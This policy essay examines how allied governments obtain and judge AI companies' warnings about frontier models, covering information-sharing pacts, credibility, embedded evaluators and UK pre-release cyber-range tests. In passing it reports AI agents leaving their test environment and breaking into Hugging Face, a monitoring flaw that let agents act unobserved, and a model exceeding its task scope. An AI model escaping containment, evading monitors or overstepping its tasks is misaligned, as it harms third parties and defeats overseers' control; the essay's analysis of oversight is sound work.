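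The members had completed their first joint guidance by the time they met in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping proper logs. The Canadian institute separately argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold weapons-related test data and details of how to get around safeguards. This work should help members understand each other's results, but neither the British government's announcement nor AISI's account mentions members warning each other about unreleased models.

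### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement already gives the companies a private channel for some of this information. All six Forum members are parties to it, as Meserole told Congress.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that the agreement covers. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) or harmful material planted in training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and this category includes information about who might try and how. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

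The agreement as announced restricted sharing to member companies, so no government receives information under those terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies next, and to build channels that include governments "as needed". Its current page on the agreement no longer mentions the restriction to members, but does not name any government as a recipient. OpenAI could therefore warn Google about a jailbreak through the Forum, and no government would learn of it unless one of the companies separately told an agency.

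Competition law gives companies a reason to share information through a go-between like the Forum. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that a government could also be the go-between, so competition law doesn't explain why the Forum leaves governments out.

CSET suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could be a point of contact for national security agencies. This might be especially useful to a small ally, because one contact could tell it about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. The Forum also has some practice in sorting information by audience. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a three-tier scheme for sharing the results of biological safety tests. The scheme balances transparency against the danger of drawing attention to harmful methods.

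But the Forum is accountable to its members, and some important developers, including xAI, do not belong to it. Meserole also wants clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, and on when information they give to US agencies could become public. Companies that are unsure about this at home will probably be more cautious with a foreign agency.

### Assessing threats together

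On all four routes, somebody else decides what the ally hears. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a small group of allies assess the most serious AI threats together. Each member would help produce the findings and see the doubts about them.

Zelikow and colleagues worry most that an enemy will use AI in a way that takes governments by surprise. Testing a company's product shows how a customer might misuse it, but a hostile state could train a different model on its own military data. Companies lack the classified intelligence to study that possibility, and studying it probably wouldn't be profitable. Zelikow and colleagues therefore want governments to work with highly dangerous models under tight security, to learn what such models can do, which signs would reveal that an enemy is building one, and how to defend against it. Governments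 would need the companies' help, because they cannot match the companies' money or staff.

They give practical reasons for doing this with allies. Companies hire from many countries, and their employees will have to believe that the work protects more than one country. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel as well as the United States. Allies can also pool expertise, energy and money.

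Zelikow and colleagues propose an intermediary body that would work in several countries, both inside and outside the companies. It would protect each company's secrets from competitors and stay separate from regulators, though it could still give them relevant information. They would start with the partnership between the British and American institutes, which had already begun testing models before release, and add countries that are "ready, willing, and able".

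They think membership of the group should depend on what the AI work requires, so it should not automatically include all of the Five Eyes, an alliance that grew out of cooperation on signals intelligence in the Second World War. The alliance has useful experience in building trust and guarding against spies, but Canada, Australia and New Zealand would not be guaranteed a place, and Japan or the Netherlands could make a good case for joining. Countries outside the group would get general guidance through wider meetings of institutes.

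The plan depends heavily on the US government, which would be formally responsible for the authoritative assessments. Zelikow and colleagues expected US rules on arms exports to obstruct multinational work. They wrote before the White House asked companies to withhold models from AISI, the partner they wanted to start with. A joint group would need to agree on terms for access before it began. Otherwise, one member could stop the work by asking the companies not to cooperate.

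### Companies as diplomats

Until such a group exists, companies will sometimes have to decide whether to contact a foreign government themselves. People who favour direct contact argue that it is faster and can continue when governments quarrel. A trade dispute between the United States and Canada need not stop an engineer in San Francisco from warning the Canadian cyber agency about a threat to hospitals. Direct contact also gives the ally some protection if the company's home government would rather keep a capability to itself.

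Distrust of government discretion is also part of the case. When the US government chose which organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, a lawyer at a free-speech group complained that nobody knew how it had picked them. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Both were talking about access to models, but a government could be just as secretive about how it chose which allies to warn.

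The best reply is that direct contact lasts through a quarrel only if the home government allows it. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that in June the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models, and the company disabled them for all users. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the order also forced Anthropic to cut off allied governments. Bloomberg reports that Anthropic later withheld its newest Mythos model from AISI without explaining why. A company in a dispute with its own government may be especially reluctant to annoy it further. So an ally cannot rely on direct contact in a serious quarrel, although the argument about speed still holds when relations are normal.

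Critics of company diplomacy object that it lets a private firm choose which states to warn. A company might favour large customers or governments that regulate it lightly, and a state it left out might never know. Some of these choices are also foreign policy judgements that nobody elected the company to make. If an allied government has a record of hacking its critics, for example, a warning about a new cyber capability could help its spies as well as its hospitals.

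In a recent essay for the Hudson Institute, Fried sees governments and AI companies competing to set the rules for access to frontier models. Alais, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argues in another recent essay that contracts between governments and technology companies increasingly settle how AI may be used, with no transparency, public accountability or remedy for the people affected. Much the same concern arises when a company combines a briefing with a sales offer.

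The strongest answer to these critics is that someone has to choose which allies to warn, whether a company, its home government or an institute does the telling. When the US government decides, British and Australian voters have no more say than when OpenAI decides. The US government also has its own reasons to favour some allies, and to keep quiet about a capability it wants to use. A company that stays silent for weeks while it waits for permission is also making a choice, because the delay leaves allies unprepared.

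This is a good argument for letting companies send warnings, but not for letting them choose the recipients one at a time. A company could agree criteria for recipients with its home government and the main allies, publish them in advance, and send the same short warning to every government that meets them. It would tell its home government at the same time, keep a record of who received what, and keep its sales staff out of the process. A home government that opposed a warning would have to object to that particular warning instead of just not passing it on.

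It makes sense for governments to agree on who gets full test results and access to an unreleased model, and for institutes to handle both, because a leak could harm every country involved. Allies should still have several ways to get information. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that after the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said of relying on particular AI models that "it is never a good idea to have one option". The same applies to warnings, since an ally that gets them from both a company and an institute is more likely to notice when one stops sending them.

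## What makes a company's account believable?

An allied government that receives a warning about a new model usually can't check the facts before it has to act. It can still consider what the company would have said if the facts were different. A warning is a poor reason to take a hospital network offline if the company would have said much the same about a harmless model. The company's silence is also weak evidence that a model is safe if it would have kept quiet about a dangerous one.

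### Trust and reliance

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control it. They trace it to beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. For an official at a briefing, these are beliefs about the company's competence, its goodwill towards the ally and its honesty.

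A company can be competent, honest or well-meaning without being all three. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, researchers from two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Before that review, OpenAI could have honestly told a ministry that its monitoring was sound, and been wrong. A competent and honest company may also care little about a particular ally, and leave out a weakness that mostly affects that country's software. And a company that means well may exaggerate a danger because it thinks a slow government will only act if alarmed.

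An allied government can expose incompetence by repeating the company's tests and dishonesty by inspecting its records. Neither check does much about a lack of goodwill, which the government can only offset by giving the company reasons to care, such as contracts or legal duties.

A government can rely on a company's model without trusting what the company says. Allied ministries may use an American model because nothing else is as good, and they may keep using it after the company gives them a misleading briefing. The company would be wrong to take this as a sign of trust, since it shows only that the ministries lack an alternative. Officials can also mistake their own reliance for trust, because it is uncomfortable to depend on a supplier they don't believe.

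### Why unverified claims carry little information

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out what an informed party can convey to a decision-maker whose interests differ from its own, when false statements carry no penalty and nobody can check them. Suppose, for example, that a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the ally wants its precautions to match the danger. The company always wants precautions 10 points lower, because they drive away customers. If the ally believed exact figures, the company would report 50 when the truth was 60. The ally would learn to add 10, the company would lower its figures further, and soon the ally could learn nothing from exact figures.

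A vaguer message can still work. Suppose the company says only whether the danger is above or below 70, and the ally sets its precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". When the danger is exactly 70, the company would like precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no preference. It prefers the milder response when the danger is lower and the stronger one when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

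If the company's and the ally's interests are 10 points apart, the ally can't get more detail than these two grades, and at 25 points or more it learns nothing. A real ally may not even know in which direction the company's interests differ from its own. A developer worried about regulation wants the ally to do less, while one selling a cyber model to the same ministry may want to impress it.

More information gets through if lying hurts the liar. Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) studies how states reassure each other when neither knows whether the other wants to cooperate or take advantage. A gesture reassures if a trustworthy state would make it but an untrustworthy one would have to give up too much to do so. If the gesture is too small, any state would make it, and if it is too large, even a trustworthy state may not dare. Kydd's cases include the end of the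 Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev cut Soviet forces in ways that would have made little sense for a government planning to attack.

A developer can make its account more believable by opening its training records to outsiders, because doing so would harm the company much more if the records contradicted what it has said than if they matched.

### How much a warning should change an ally's mind

The numbers in this example are also invented. Before hearing from the company, an ally thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. The company warns about 90% of dangerous models, but also about 30% of safe ones, because a warning advertises how capable a model is.

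Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The company gives 90 warnings about dangerous models and 270 about safe ones. Only 90 of the 360 warnings are therefore correct, so a warning raises the probability of danger from 10% to 25%. In symbols, this is Bayes' rule:

P(danger given a warning) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%

If outside checks cut false warnings to 5% of safe models, the company gives 45 false warnings instead of 270, and each warning has a 67% chance of being true. The ally then has good reason to start expensive repairs, even though the model and the company's words may be the same as before.

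Companies can also fail by hiding dangers. If the company warns about only half of dangerous models and still warns about 30% of safe ones, it is silent about 50 dangerous models and 630 safe ones. A model it doesn't warn about then has a 7.4% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1.6% for the company that warns about 90% of dangerous models.

| Company's behaviour | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Danger after a warning | Danger after silence |
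|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertises through warnings | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Same, with outside checks on warnings | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| Advertises, and hides half its dangerous models | 50% | 30% | 16% | 7.4% |

An ally whose estimate of the chance of danger falls only from 10% to 7.4% has learned very little from the company's silence. Checking the company's warnings would not help, because a company that hides a danger won't warn anyone about it. Somebody has to be able to examine models the company has said nothing about, before there is any particular reason for suspicion.

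### Reasons for a company to be accurate

Companies that expect to brief the same governments for years have a reputation to protect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that exaggerating in one briefing brings a company business worth 10. If an ally catches the exaggeration, it ignores what the company says at each later launch, and the company loses 3 each time. With five launches to come, the company would lose 15, which is more than it gained. With only two to come, it would lose 6 and still be 4 better off. If the ally catches exaggeration only half the time, the expected loss over five launches is 7.5, so exaggerating would be profitable on average.

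False warnings are hard to catch. If a company warns of AI-assisted attacks and none follow, the warning may have been false, or the repairs it prompted may have worked. Reputation therefore works best at keeping a company honest about claims that others can later check, such as a release date or a reproducible test score.

An admission that harms the company is easier to believe than a boast. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the share of misaligned outcomes in an internal test of computer use had fallen from 18.8% with the previous model to 3.4% with Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. OpenAI also said that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. An ally can give this admission more weight than the test result, since OpenAI had little to gain from inventing it.

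Even so, a company chooses which faults to admit, and admitting a few minor ones can make the rest of its account look more candid than it is. Timing also matters, because a company gets less credit for an admission once others are likely to find out anyway. OpenAI was late in telling Australia about an intrusion by its agents.

Legal liability gives a company a reason to be truthful even if the ally wouldn't catch a false statement itself. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how they will manage catastrophic risks. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements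 about catastrophic risk. A false briefing to a foreign ministry might break that rule, but only California's attorney general could sue over it.

California's attorney general has shown some willingness to sue. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general as calling the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". State officials also have other leverage over the company. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, attorneys general secured commitments from OpenAI about this kind of safety decision. An allied government benefits from this pressure but can't direct it, and a company facing a lawsuit may also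 become more guarded in what it tells anyone.

Employees often know whether a briefing left something out. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company, but not those who report them to a British or Australian agency.

OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers may also discourage people from speaking up. The three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi writes that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information with outside collaborators, and that the dismissals could have a chilling effect whether or not they were justified. If staff can't safely talk to evaluators the company invited, they are unlikely to talk to a foreign government.

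### Outside audit and embedded evaluators

An outside audit directly changes the rate of false warnings. In one form, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as confirmation, outsiders examine how a developer did its own assessments and whether its conclusions are well supported. Outsiders can also use their own methods. OpenAI has let independent teams do this on early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the subjects they assessed for GPT-5 included deception and offensive cyber ability.

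Governments can test some models themselves, but private evaluators often work under terms that limit what anyone else learns. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account. METR stated this at the top of the account so readers could allow for it. In the summer's review of the monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. CNA reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

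Evaluators also have limits. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. An ally therefore needs to know how long an auditor had and what its staff read themselves, as well as who the auditor was.

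Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months, with access to its internal systems. They can examine models the company has not announced, so they are one of the few checks on what it leaves undisclosed. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let in such evaluators and give them the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has since given METR's researchers employee-level access, according to *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ*, from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern in the field about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models by itself.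 This suggests that an evaluator working inside a company can still publish unsettling findings.

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They cover four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Paid by OpenAI? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Yes | Only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
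| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Yes | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward | No | One training run. A broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception are good enough | No | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

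Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), the source of the details on payment, adds that METR and Transluce may accept computing credits. Refusing money only partly removes an evaluator's reason to keep the company happy, because the evaluator still depends on the company for its next invitation.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce says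 this is not comparable to employee-level access. A longer assessment should follow in early 2027.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused, according to the terms thezvi quotes.

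Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that the company has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

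The critics are right that the access falls short of what Altman promised, and most of the evidence for this comes from the evaluators' own published terms. But the agreements should still make OpenAI's account of itself more believable, because four capable groups will examine claims that previously rested largely on its word. For an ally, thezvi points out a more serious gap, which is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

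The published terms don't give allied governments access to the findings or mention the US government as a recipient. Full reports go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Allies, like everyone else, can read what the evaluators publish, but what Transluce publishes excludes anything about internal-only models, the models allies know least about.

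The committee is a limited substitute for an outside reader. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by campaigners who oppose the company's structure, says that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the board of the business.

An ally could ask for more without sending its own staff into OpenAI, by proposing that evaluators give their unredacted findings to one agreed institute, such as AISI, under secrecy rules and with the US government's consent. Until then, the most useful part of the public reports may be the list Transluce has promised of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If OpenAI refuses a great deal, an ally should treat the company's account more like an unverified one.

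### What past conduct shows

An ally can also look at whether companies have kept earlier promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

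OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

The study is less informative about sharing with governments because it has only one indicator for this and none for foreign governments in particular. A company could earn the point without ever having briefed an ally. Conversely, a company that briefed the Five Eyes thoroughly but secretly could unfairly get the same zero as one that told them nothing, because Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence. They acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without saying so, or may lack the authority to reveal what they told a government.

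Stelling and colleagues graded the promises in 12 companies' safety frameworks, not the companies' conduct. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies omitting practices that their competitors' frameworks already include.

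Stelling and colleagues accept that the standard is demanding for such a young industry. They also warn that a company's written framework may not match what it does, and that scoring involves judgement. Their findings are still relevant to anyone who receives a briefing. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

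If a company tells a ministry that a model's risk is "acceptable" under its framework, the ministry may be unable to find out what that means. Stelling and colleagues treat transparency as one part of governance. The median governance score was 20%, but that score also covers decision-making, audit and the role of the board. Neither study therefore gives an ally a usable score for how well companies inform foreign governments. The allies could produce one by keeping a shared record of what each company told them, when, and whether it turned out to be right.

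Newer scores suggest that the ranking of companies is only partly stable. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. Anthropic again received the highest overall grade, though OpenAI was ahead on risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all received failing grades. An allied government that formed its opinion of xAI or Meta a year earlier would need to revise it.

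### Warnings and commercial motives

Some critics think companies warn about danger because it is good for business. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors and that governments should not let them form a "safety cartel". Both firms have warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that the firms called for slower development just as those models began to undercut them on price. In a September report, Mozilla put the open models only about four months behind the leading closed American ones.

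Both critics also believe that the companies' fears are largely genuine, which makes their argument more useful to an ally. A company can believe a warning and also profit from it. In the worked example, the commercial motive makes the company warn about 30% of safe models. This greatly weakens a warning as evidence, but the warning still raises the probability of danger from 10% to 25%, so an ally that ignored every self-interested warning would lose information.

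Allied governments have most reason to be sceptical when a company's warning is about a rival's product or supports a rule that would burden competitors. They can check warnings about open-weight models without the company's help. A company's claims about its own closed models are harder to check, so governments have to look for signs that the company believes what it is saying.

A costly delay makes a company's warning about its model more believable. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, and ITPro reports that OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Both companies gave up sales while competitors kept selling. That is hard to explain if the warnings were pure marketing, since a company that only wanted publicity could have issued the warning and sold the model anyway.

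But outsiders don't know how much a delay cost the company. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and releasing it could bring lawsuits, so a company with no concern for the public might have held it back too. OpenAI made its decision after the Hugging Face attack, when it was under heavy pressure. And giving a powerful model only to selected partners can add to its prestige. By Kydd's reasoning, a delay is reassuring only to the extent that an untrustworthy company would have refused it. Delays are also weak evidence of openness towards allies, since a company can withhold a model from the market without telling any foreign government why.

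A company could make its explanation for delaying a release more convincing by committing to the delay in advance. Before testing begins, it could tell its home government and an allied institute which test result would stop the release. An outside evaluator could then confirm the result. If the model produced that result and the company held it back, the ally would know that the company had not chosen its explanation afterwards. Few current frameworks are precise enough for this, but a company could do it for a single model without rewriting its framework.

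## What does testing before release let an ally check?

When an ally's own staff can use a model before customers do, they can see what it does and have less need to guess at the company's motives. AISI is the main example of a foreign government body with this access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, and that Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

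### From agreement to published result

A test starts with a voluntary agreement between the developer and the government. The two sides need to settle which models the testers will see, how the testers will protect the company's secrets and what they may publish.

In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). The new agreements cover tests before and after release, information-sharing and voluntary product improvements (Digital Watch, *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*). CAISI had also renegotiated the older agreements to match instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National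 Security Testing*). A change of government can therefore alter the terms of testing even in the developer's own country.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). That is a lot of practice for a small agency, though the number doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was.

The developer then gives the testers access, which can take several forms.

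| Form of access | What it lets testers do | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to the model | Set the model tasks and read its answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers | Testers have only the company's account |
| Version with reduced safeguards | Measure what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards | A refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| Documents | Compare their results with the company's, and learn how the test version differs from the one for sale | Testers repeat old work or misread a result |
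| Staff time | Ask the company's engineers about faults and odd answers | A technical fault looks like a weakness in the model |

The second form matters most for measuring dangerous capabilities. AISI has tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and Edwards reports that CAISI also receives models with reduced safeguards. CAISI can also test in classified settings and works with a taskforce from several US agencies.

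The test period is usually short. SecureBio, a private evaluator of biological risks, gives the timetable of one test in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later, and got near-final versions of the model on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio had 18 days for the whole test, and only a week with the near-final versions.

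Testers send feedback before release, while the company can still act on it. SecureBio found that an early version, with OpenAI's outer filters switched off, rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. A government that received only a briefing could not have found this fault or confirmed the fix.

A government with its own testers can act on findings that other governments have not yet read, because publication comes last, often after the model is on sale. AISI published its main findings on the cyber abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, two weeks after the release. The British Prime Minister saw them before giving a speech about AI on 30 November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

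### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, some sceptics thought it was exaggerating the danger, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts. A ministry that had heard only from Anthropic could not have known whether the sceptics were right.

AISI tested Mythos Preview directly. The model succeeded 73% of the time in short, expert-level exercises that require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

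Exercises like these test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI had started with public exercises but found them too simple and unrealistic for advanced models.

One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from surveying the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

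Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but too few to show how reliably it can do it. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. In the same round of testing, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The rise from three successes to six between versions of the first model is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable versions would show a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about one time in five. A second range gives better evidence. There, the newer version completed a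 seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that attack before.

AISI's tests gave the British government information that a briefing from Anthropic could not. AISI had run the same range on models from two competing companies, so it could measure how far ahead Mythos Preview was. A company can rarely make this comparison with a rival's unreleased model, and it has an interest in the result. AISI also found that the model did better with more computing power, up to the largest budget tested, so a well-funded attacker might get further than the published scores suggested.

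The tests also showed the limits of what could be claimed about Mythos Preview. The ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's commentary, credits AISI with confirming part of Anthropic's account while countering the most extreme fears. A ministry could use AISI's findings to decide which systems to repair first.

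Repeated tests also show how fast capabilities are growing. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI needed results from many models and several companies to see this, because one company's briefings would have shown only part of it.

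### A harder network

"The Last Ones" soon became too easy to distinguish the best models. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. But GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

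AISI disclosed that the test was easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI describes the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026).

That description is fair for what the models did inside the network, since better tools or a larger budget could have improved their results. It is less fair for an attack from outside, because the configuration error meant the models did not have to do part of that work. AISI plans to test each starting position separately in the next version.

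The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, responded by repeating its existing advice with more urgency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. It told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix flaws within hours instead of days (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). It also said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

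An ally should be wary of relying on a single test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's range was also hardened, but the same model solved it every time. The two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", and the configuration error may explain part of the gap. A ministry that had read only one of the reports would have been too confident that the model could, or could not, attack hardened targets.

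### What a test cannot settle

Time is the most obvious constraint. A typical successful GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so 11 runs in a row would take almost 20 days. Testers can run several at once, but they still have to read the records, look for faults and repeat anything doubtful. A short test period therefore favours existing tests over new ones designed for the model's strengths.

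Access also depends on the developer's goodwill. For example, AISI had no legal remedy when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1. Like a private evaluator, AISI has to consider whether developers will invite it to test again.

The tested version may differ from the one customers receive. Sometimes the difference is deliberate, since testers need the safeguards off to measure capability. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the released version has stricter safeguards. But a company can also improve a model after the test. Epoch AI notes that there were two versions of Mythos Preview and that some of the public evidence comes from the earlier, weaker one. An ally that relied on that evidence would have underestimated the later version.

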